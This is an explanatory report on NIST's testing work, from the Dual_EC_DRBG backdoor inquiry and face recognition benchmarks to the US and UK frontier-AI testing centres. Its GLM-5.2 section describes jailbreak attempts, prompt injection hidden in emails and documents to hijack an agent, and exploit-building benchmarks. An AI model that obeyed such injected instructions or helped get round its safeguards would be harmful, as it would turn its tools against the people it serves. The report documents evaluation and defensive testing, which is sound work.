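They blamed staffing first. When NIST wrote the guideline, it had no experts in elliptic curves, and its few cryptographers were working on many projects at once. The cryptographers concentrated on the algorithms they understood and left this one to the NSA. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, concluded that NIST had "failed to exercise independent judgment". NIST's staff told the experts that they had asked whether they thought this algorithm had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one.

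Felten also blamed the committee process. Standards committees work by compromise, and often accept a harmless-looking proposal with one determined backer. NIST was supposed to judge for itself, but adopted too much of the ANSI text. Its staff also handled objections informally, and NIST later struggled to document who had decided what, or why.

The experts disagreed about how much they could conclude. Ronald Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, thought the back door was almost certain, and Felten thought it was highly likely. Steven Lipner of Microsoft saw in NIST's account no clear signs of a deliberate attempt. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, found NIST negligent but could not tell whether it had been complicit.

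The committee recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, document its decisions openly, use public competitions where appropriate, and seek changes to its obligations towards the NSA where they limited its independence. NIST could still take the NSA's advice, but NIST had to be able to assess that advice and reject it. Some of the experts went further. Rivest suggested a team of about 40 cryptographers, and wanted every exchange with the NSA about standards to be in writing and on the public record. Preneel thought that the legal duty to coordinate with the NSA should ideally end.

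### What NIST changed

In its reply to the committee in early 2015, NIST reported an additional $6 million for its cryptographic work. It promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It was also creating an appeals process for people who believed it had broken its own procedures, and reviewing its agreement with the NSA. NIST had sometimes named NSA co-authors only in the acknowledgements, as it did in this guideline, but would now list them as authors, according to Kelsey in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*. Kelsey said these procedures might help prevent another such case but "mostly they're not enough", and put more weight on expertise, a change of culture at NIST and different dealings with the NSA.

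NIST's promise was narrower than Rivest's proposal because it covered comments on drafts but not private advice to NIST's staff. That difference became important in NIST's next big project, the search for post-quantum cryptography (encryption that a future quantum computer could not break).

### The post-quantum competition

NIST ran the project as an open contest, modeled on the competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001. In that competition, teams from around the world submitted designs and attacked each other's. Two Belgians won, and only one of the fifteen entries was entirely American. The post-quantum work continues, and nine candidates moved forward in May (Smith, 2026, *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*).

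Kostyuk and Landau see the contest as evidence that NIST has regained cryptographers' trust. They also argue that NIST has no credible rival. That makes the evidence harder to interpret, because people with no alternative will use NIST's standards whether or not they trust it.

Daniel Bernstein, the sharpest critic, helped to design several of the candidates and so has a stake in the outcome. In March 2022 he requested the project's records, including those of meetings with the NSA. According to MuckRock's *Newer records regarding NSA, NIST, and post-quantum cryptography*, NIST released nothing for half a year, until after he had sued. In one of the records, an NSA employee sent NIST a sentence stating that the security of a design called NewHope was, in a technical sense, never better than that of Kyber, a rival that NIST had preferred. *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights*, a page on the released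 records, reports that almost the same sentence appeared in NIST's official explanation, and calls the argument mathematically wrong.

The sentence does not show that Kyber is weak. Researchers outside the NSA designed it, and others have attacked it in public for years. Dual_EC_DRBG did not go through years of public attack before its adoption. NIST denies hiding the NSA's involvement, but an unattributed NSA argument entered a NIST report after the reforms, and the public learned of it through a lawsuit. The competition made it much harder to get a weak algorithm past outside experts, but it did not make the NSA's advice public.

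Outsiders can at least dispute NIST's reasoning in public. In *Classic McEliece*, a message to NIST's mailing list, Bernstein (2025) said that a NIST report overstated one of that algorithm's resource requirements fourfold. Bernstein then formally requested a correction, and NIST (2025) replied by letter in August.

Another dispute is whether to keep elliptic-curve encryption as a second layer around the new methods, so that an attacker would have to break both. Slashdot's *Cryptologist DJB Criticizes Push to Finalize Non-Hybrid Security for Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports Bernstein's allegation that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, are trying to get NIST to adopt standards without the second layer. A single layer is simpler, so preferring one is not evidence of sabotage. The second layer would still protect users if the new method had a flaw, whether deliberate or accidental.

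## NIST's tests of face recognition software

Border officers, police forces and phone makers use face recognition software to judge whether two photographs show the same person. NIST has tested this software continuously since 2017, in one of the longest-running programmes of commercial AI testing by a public measurement institute. It designs the tests itself and runs them on its own computers, whereas in the random-number case it relied on the NSA's judgement. It publishes error rates under each developer's name, though the Bureau used to be reluctant to name brands.

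The programme began as the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT). In 2023 NIST changed the name of the part that deals with identity to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), but kept the procedures.

### From submission to published score

Face recognition software converts a photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, that captures features of the face. It then calculates a similarity score for two templates and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. In verification, the software compares one photograph with another, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In identification, it searches a database, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots.

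To enter the test, a developer writes its software to fit an interface that NIST specifies, then sends NIST the compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. Entry is free, and NIST accepts one submission per developer every four months. NIST (2019) requires developers to show high accuracy in verification before they enter the identification test. NIST runs each program on photographs that it keeps from the developers and adds the error rates to a public table.

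The test photographs come from US government work such as policing, visas and border control. Developers cannot train their software on them or use them to practice for the test. Developers learn something from each score, but only slowly, because they can submit just one entry every four months.

Because the test data are secret, outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. In 2019 NIST replaced the mugshots it had used since February 2017 with a set that had far more reliable identity labels (NIST 2019). Mislabelled photographs had made the software look less accurate than it was, because a program that correctly rejected a match between two different people was marked wrong if their photographs were labelled as the same person.

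### Two kinds of error

No single percentage can describe the accuracy of this software, as Patrick Grother, the NIST computer scientist who runs the tests, explains in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photographs of the same person that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate. These invented figures show the trade-off for one program:

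| Threshold | False matches in 1,000,000 comparisons of different people | False non-matches in 1,000 comparisons of the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 2 |
| Medium | 100 | 5 |
| High | 10 | 20 |

Developers score similarity on different scales, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, so their programs can't be compared at a single threshold. NIST instead finds the threshold at which each program reaches a chosen false match rate, such as 1 in 100,000, and compares the false non-match rates at those thresholds.

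At the medium threshold in the table, the false match rate is 1 in 10,000, so a million comparisons of different people yield 100 false matches. If one group has ten times that rate at the same threshold, a million comparisons within that group yield 1,000. The operator could in theory set a higher threshold for the group, but most systems use one fixed threshold for everyone because they have no way to adjust it to the person in the photograph.

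Searching a database multiplies the risk of a false match. For programs that compare a face with each person on file in turn, NIST (2022) calculates that the chance of a false alarm is roughly the false match rate times the number of people on file, provided the result is small. With a false match rate of 1 in 10 million and 100,000 people on file, about 1% of searches for someone who is not in the database raise a false alarm. With a rate of 1 in 1 million, nearly 10% do.

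### The 2019 study

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) measured how error rates differ between demographic groups. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots and pictures from immigration benefit applications, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had a record of race. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute, and chose 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

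False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. False match rates were also higher for women than for men, and higher for children and old people than for the middle-aged.

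Several algorithms from China reversed part of this pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces. This suggests that the choice of training photographs causes much of the gap. Some identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives. According to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019), a repost of NIST's announcement, the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

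Grother and colleagues could detect the gaps in false matches because they kept the threshold fixed, as real systems do. Most academic studies had instead fixed the false match rate and compared only false non-matches, which hides any difference in false matches. Two widely cited studies of bias had tested software that classifies faces by sex, not face recognition.

The Security Industry Association, the industry's trade group, disputed the importance of the findings. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that on the mugshots only 4 of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group. The association is right that a hundredfold gap can separate two very small numbers, but 1% is a lenient limit. At that rate, a door lock would admit one impostor in a hundred, and a search of 100,000 people would return about a thousand wrong matches. Whether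 a smaller rate is harmless depends on the size of the database and on what happens to the person wrongly matched.

### Accuracy and gaps since then

The best programs now make very few errors on good photographs. In February 2023 Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that software from the French company Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% of faces in the test with 12 million mugshots. In August 2026 Idemia claimed first place in every mugshot search, and according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), it said it had cut errors on visa photographs by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. The leaders in verification were largely the same in March 2026 as in January, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The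 developer Neurotechnology counts 451 developers in NIST's verification table.

Some programs still have much higher false alarm rates for some groups than for others. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes the current identification test, which searches for 654,431 people in a database of 349,746. The sample results include false alarm rates about 200 times higher for East Asian women and about 19 times higher for West African women than for Eastern European women. In another case, the rate was no more than three times the Eastern European rate.

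NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on the database. It holds 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to produce a false alarm. If false alarms rise in proportion to group size, this difference accounts for a factor of about 3.4, leaving a gap of roughly 60-fold. The database holds only 10,675 West African women, so their 19-fold gap would be closer to 50-fold with equal numbers.

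The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false non-matches largely to poor photography, such as underexposure of dark skin or a camera set at the wrong height. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, and one cause is too few faces from the affected group in the training data. A border agency can reduce false non-matches by buying better lighting, but it has to rely on the developer to retrain the software.

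### Limits of the tests

Developers choose whether to enter NIST's tests and which software to submit. Grother and colleagues describe the 2019 entries as prototypes that were not necessarily available as finished products. NIST's score therefore applies to the program it received, and a buyer has to check separately that the product on sale uses the same program.

Most of the photographs are also much better than street footage. Even the border photographs, the worst of the 2019 sets, show people standing in front of a camera to be photographed. NIST has run a separate test on video of crowds and crime scenes, but its main rankings come from still photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how police arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a search with a grainy picture of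 a hooded, partly hidden face. In such searches, investigators often set no similarity threshold, so the software returns, say, the 50 most similar faces whether or not the right person is on file. The outcome then depends on the people who look through them.

NIST has no power over how anyone uses the software and can only advise owners to test it on their own photographs. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to watch for suspected shoplifters, and its system produced thousands of false matches. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, not NIST, banned the company from using the technology for five years.

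Developers advertise their rankings. In 1953 the Bureau barred manufacturers from using its name in advertisements, whereas NIST now prints a disclaimer that it endorses no product. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) cites its results as proof of "leadership in trusted biometrics". ROC (2025) presented itself as the leading American-made option, and Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* compares it only with Western suppliers, leaving out the Chinese companies that had topped several categories in 2023. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports a rise from 289th place to 178th. But the publicity also gives developers a reason to enter a voluntary test, and buyers can check the claims because NIST publishes the full tables.

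### The AI Technology Evaluation

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform that extends the use of sequestered data to other kinds of AI. Outside organisations supply an unpublished dataset and a task. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them and publishes the results by name. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to start with a handful of tests and grow to hundreds.

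The first three tests are for models that take both images and text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials in each, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* showed scores for a single unnamed "Example Model 1" in mid-August:

| Task | Trials | Measure (lower is better) | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read charts from quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error | 0.27 |
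| Check whether software has correctly identified genetic variants | 10,000 | Average error rate | 0.56 |
| Spot a public safety emergency in three video frames | 3,000 | Detection cost | 0.069 |

On genetics, the example model did worse than a model that gave the same answer every time, which would have an average error rate of 0.5.

The emergency score depends heavily on a choice by the test's designers. In the specification, NIST (2026) assumes that 1% of real cases are emergencies and treats a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed emergency. The score is then:

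detection cost = miss rate + 1,980 × false alarm rate

The factor 1,980 is 20 × 0.99/0.01. With at most 3,000 trials, a single false alarm adds at least 0.66 to the score, so the example model's 0.069 means it raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of emergencies. But a model that raises one false alarm in 10,000 cases would usually raise none in the test, although that rate should add about 0.2 to its score. The test needs far more trials to measure false alarms, the error it penalises most. An emergency service might also prefer the opposite weighting, since a missed fire usually does more harm than an unnecessary look at the screen.

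### Models that stay on the developer's servers

NIST can control its face recognition tests because developers can give it their whole product as a file. The method works equally well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the file for anyone to run. AITE's example model is open source. The developers of the most capable general-purpose models, however, usually keep them on their own servers and sell access.

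NIST's *FAQs* say that developers can submit any model that fits the platform's interface and that NIST will protect submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret. They don't say whether a developer must hand over the model or can let NIST query it remotely. With remote queries, NIST would send the test images and prompts to the developer's servers. NIST would still hold the answers, but the developer could keep the questions and have experts work out the answers, so NIST could count on the data being unseen only for the first test. NIST would also have to trust that the model it tested was the one the developer was selling.

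Contracts can replace some of this lost control. In 2024 NIST ran a pilot called ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), in which developers gave it access to language-model applications. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the application had to return to the same starting state for each session, no human could help write the answers, and NIST had to be able to log everything. These rules make cheating a breach of the terms, but NIST cannot inspect the developer's servers to detect it. NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference* also ruled out using the results for oversight or certification.

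Even with the file, NIST would face a harder question about what to measure. Face recognition software does one job, with a right answer for each trial, while a general-purpose model does thousands of jobs. NIST warns that AITE scores may not carry over to new tasks. The emergency test also gives every model the same fixed prompt, which makes the comparison fair but leaves no room for elicitation. This matters little to a buyer who will use the model the same way, but much more when testing for dangerous abilities. A separate centre within NIST does that testing on frontier models, under agreements with their developers.

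## The US government's testing centre for frontier AI models

The Commerce Department set up NIST's centre for testing frontier models in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, and called it the AI Safety Institute. Howard Lutnick, President Donald Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By then Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes.

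The centre's purpose changed as well as its name. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when Lutnick relaunched the institute, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The centre now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as models helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The small office that looks for dangers in American models also promotes the companies that make them, since its job, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

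### Agreements with developers

The centre cannot require a company to hand over a model. According to MeriTalk, it announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) lists the main terms. The testers get access to models before and after release and share their results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards. The developer waives its terms of service, which would otherwise stop the testers from trying to break those safeguards. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

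The centre chairs a task force called TRAINS, whose members include the NSA and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. The agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not yet seen. The presentation and the May announcement describe results going to developers and government agencies, but neither mentions a duty to publish. This probably helps explain why five large companies signed though no law required it. If the findings stay private, a developer risks little embarrassment, but customers cannot find out whether the centre discovered a problem or whether the developer fixed it.

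### The evaluation of GLM-5.2

The centre has published more about Chinese models than about any other subject. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump asked it to evaluate them, including for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Its first big report, on the developer DeepSeek, came out that September. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models did worse on nearly all the benchmarks and repeated inaccurate party narratives four times as often as the American models.

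CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a fuller picture of how the centre works. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released on 16 June 2026. The report compares it with American and Chinese rivals on nine benchmarks of ability, and separately tests its safeguards.

Two of the benchmarks measure hacking. In ExploitBench, the model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and must build an exploit, a program that turns a flaw into an attack. The score is the percentage of 16 milestones that the model reaches across all the flaws, from crashing the software to running the attacker's own code. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking course. For software engineering, the centre used the public SWE-Bench Verified, where a model repairs real faults in existing programs,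 and its own unpublished PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another language. The remaining benchmarks cover science and mathematics.

These are six of the nine results, in per cent, with standard errors. Anthropic makes Opus and Mythos, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
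| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.5 ± 0.5 |

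The mathematics scores are too high to separate the models. The two software benchmarks show why an evaluator might want its own test items. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it trails the older Opus 4.6 by about 4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 18 on PortBench, which is private. Opus 4.6 scored 79% and 60% on these benchmarks in an evaluation that NIST published in May. The gap may be wider on PortBench because the public problems leaked into GLM-5.2's training. But PortBench is also much harder, and a harder test can spread models further apart without any leak.

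To combine the benchmarks into one scale, the centre borrowed item response theory from school examinations. It assumes that each model i has a single ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Software estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks. The centre rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points above it should solve the task 10 times out of 11. Because the method estimates task difficulty, it can place models that did not all take the same tests on one scale. But it treats ability as one quantity, so a model that is strong in science and weak at hacking gets a score in between. The centre fitted a separate scale for hacking.

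On these scales GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking it was about level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The British government's counterpart, the AI Security Institute, ran its own tests and estimated the gap in hacking at four to seven months.

The safeguard tests gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a jailbreak, wording designed to get round refusals. But it never refused to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks, where nothing in the prompt sounded criminal. It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did. The testers also tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, but none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. Such results overstate the safety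 of any open-weight model, because a user who has the file can remove all its refusals.

The centre needed less outside help to test the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, than to test the American models. Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on rented servers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. They reached the American models through cloud services, with the outer safety filters switched off for capability tests, so they had to rely on others to supply the right version.

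The scores also depend on how the testers set up each run. Z.ai's recommended prompt raised the mathematics scores by 5–10%. Two weeks later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, gave GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score as 24%, not 21.4%, without explaining the difference. The difference is too small to change the ranking but larger than the standard errors suggest.

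### A dismissal and an executive order

In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director, but reversed the decision within days. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) says officials reportedly pushed Burns out after four days. Mitchell's article of 23 April describes the episode as a change of plan and includes a correction to an earlier statement that Burns would leave the centre. Chris Fall then became director and announced the agreements of 5 May. The administration needed no law or hearing to remove Burns, as in Allen Astin's case in 1953.

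Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build working attacks without human help, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, said the government was largely unprepared. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. CISA, the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

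Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. Those agencies also set a secret threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer, which can refuse, for up to 30 days of access before the model goes to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. By comparison, some outside testers of Anthropic's models got a week in 2025.

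The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. It proposes that publicly sponsored research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while the agencies keep the final decision.

The agencies have a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since a published hacking test could help attackers. But they could still publish the testing procedure, as NIST does for face recognition. The NSA's record is also a reason for caution. Outsiders found the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG by reading the algorithm, which they will not be able to do with this benchmark.

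The White House finished the testing framework by its early August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Control over releases

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes a restriction that limited access to citizens. Nolan, in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon*, writes that the directive forced Anthropic to disable both models for every customer. Both accounts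 may be right, since an online service cannot easily check its users' citizenship and may have had to shut everyone out.

The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that these interventions amount to a licensing system in practice.

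A developer that submits an unreleased model for the centre's voluntary tests is now giving it to a unit of the department that can take a model off the market. Some developers may cooperate more readily to stay on good terms with the government, while others may share less or share later. The agreements don't prevent either response.

### What the centre stopped publishing

On 9 June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two senior White House officials about the reported pause. Budd (2026) argued that public findings help researchers and that the centre's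 work on DeepSeek had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese software. He welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

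CAISI (2026) posted its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, nine days after completing it. A joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the centre published a report on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September and called it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. NIST's list of the centre's postings also includes guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. A draft guide to measuring how much AI increases people's abilities is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

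NIST's list includes a joint British and American test of a model before its release, from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. After the renaming in June 2025, the list includes no report devoted to a named American model, although the centre was testing such models under its agreements. So the June instruction did not end a regular series of these reports. It seems to have turned the centre's habit of not publishing them into a rule, and to have delayed reports on Chinese models for some weeks.

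American models were still used for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report names three of them and gives their scores, including Mythos Preview's 57.2% on ExploitBench. Six days later, the text of the Kimi K3 assessment refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", which completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. The change may reflect the British partner's preferences or a new American rule, but the assessment does not show which.

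The missing reports are also the hardest to replace, because very few outsiders can test an unreleased American model with its safeguards off. Any competent laboratory can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, as the British institute did with GLM-5.2. The published reports also have commercial uses. Fasano and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, cited the centre's GLM-5.3 findings alongside their own tests, in which simple techniques got round that model's safeguards 64–100% of the time and never got round those of Claude, Anthropic's own model. The comparison may well be accurate, but there is no matching government report on Claude to compare it with.

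### The budget

The Associated Press puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Congress appropriated up to that amount for the 2026 financial year. IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million because it also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology, spread over two years. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the smaller figure is a better guide to what the centre can count on.

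IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year. IFP calculated that doing everything in the AI Action Plan would take $84 million, and a bare minimum $26 million. IFP is campaigning for a larger centre, but it published its assumptions. OpenAI has also asked for more money and support for the centre, which suggests that at least one company it tests does not see it as a threat.

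### Reporting to the White House

Fall resigned as director after a few months. The head of NIST has been acting director since. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

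Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the news agency that such institutions should rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had warned in June that the administration's susceptibility to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

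Others think that a link to the White House would give a tiny office more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence. The centre's agreements give it no way to delay a dangerous release, but the administration showed in June that it can do so overnight, so a finding that reaches the president's staff quickly could matter more than one in a NIST report. The argument about money is weaker, because the administration had already requested $27 million through the ordinary budget before the new arrangement became public.

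The same influence gives others more reason to interfere with the findings, as in the AD-X2 dispute. The centre's results now concern companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a bad result could lead to a model's withdrawal. The Associated Press story describes a fear that officials might change results but gives no example of this happening. The restrictions on publication and the removal of a director are better documented. An informal reporting line leaves fewer records than a written order, so Congress may find it hard to establish whether anyone has interfered further.

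## The UK AI Security Institute and the international joint tests

The British government tests frontier models through the AI Security Institute in London. The institute has about eight times the American centre's funding but no more legal power over developers. It publishes critical reports on named American models. Companies give it access to their models voluntarily, and in autumn 2026 the White House asked two of them to withhold access.

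### Money, staff and mandate

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the AI Security Institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Associated Press's comparison with the American centre implies a budget of about $80 million a year. The government calls it the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks in the institute's summer 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as IFP estimates the American centre could afford.

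In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Security Informed describes a shift towards cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development, with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner. The institute also lost its work on bias, copyright and freedom of speech, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), and the fact-checking charity Full Fact objected. The new remit still leaves some room for other subjects, and the institute has since published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

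### Models on loan

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the British and American testers. It describes the agreements as useful to the company, citing joint attempts to break its safeguards against biological misuse. Google DeepMind has a research memorandum with the institute. The UK government says the institute tests leading systems before and after release, and that its findings help companies decide how to release them.

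Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the institute cannot compel anyone to share a model, and that only legislation could change this. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 at the beginning of September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, although American testers did get access. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, describes the omission as the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that Anthropic gave no explanation, and that in the same period it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency an older model, Mythos 5.

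The British government could do little about it. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". A tester who misses early access can normally buy the product later, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access.

A second refusal followed within weeks, this time at the US government's request. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) cites a *Politico* report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the models from British testers until American agencies had tested them. A US official justified this by saying that "they're American companies"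 and that the policy covered every new frontier model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) gives another reason, that officials wanted to secure American systems first.

The administration dropped the request after 17 days, according to a *Telegraph* report carried in the Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the companies nor the White House had commented at the time. The institute therefore needs the goodwill of the developers and, at least for American models, the tolerance of a foreign government.

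### Inspect

The institute runs its tests on Inspect, software that it released as open source in 2024. A test in Inspect, called a task, has three parts:

- The dataset is a list of samples. Each has an input for the model and usually a target, which is the right answer or a description of a good one.
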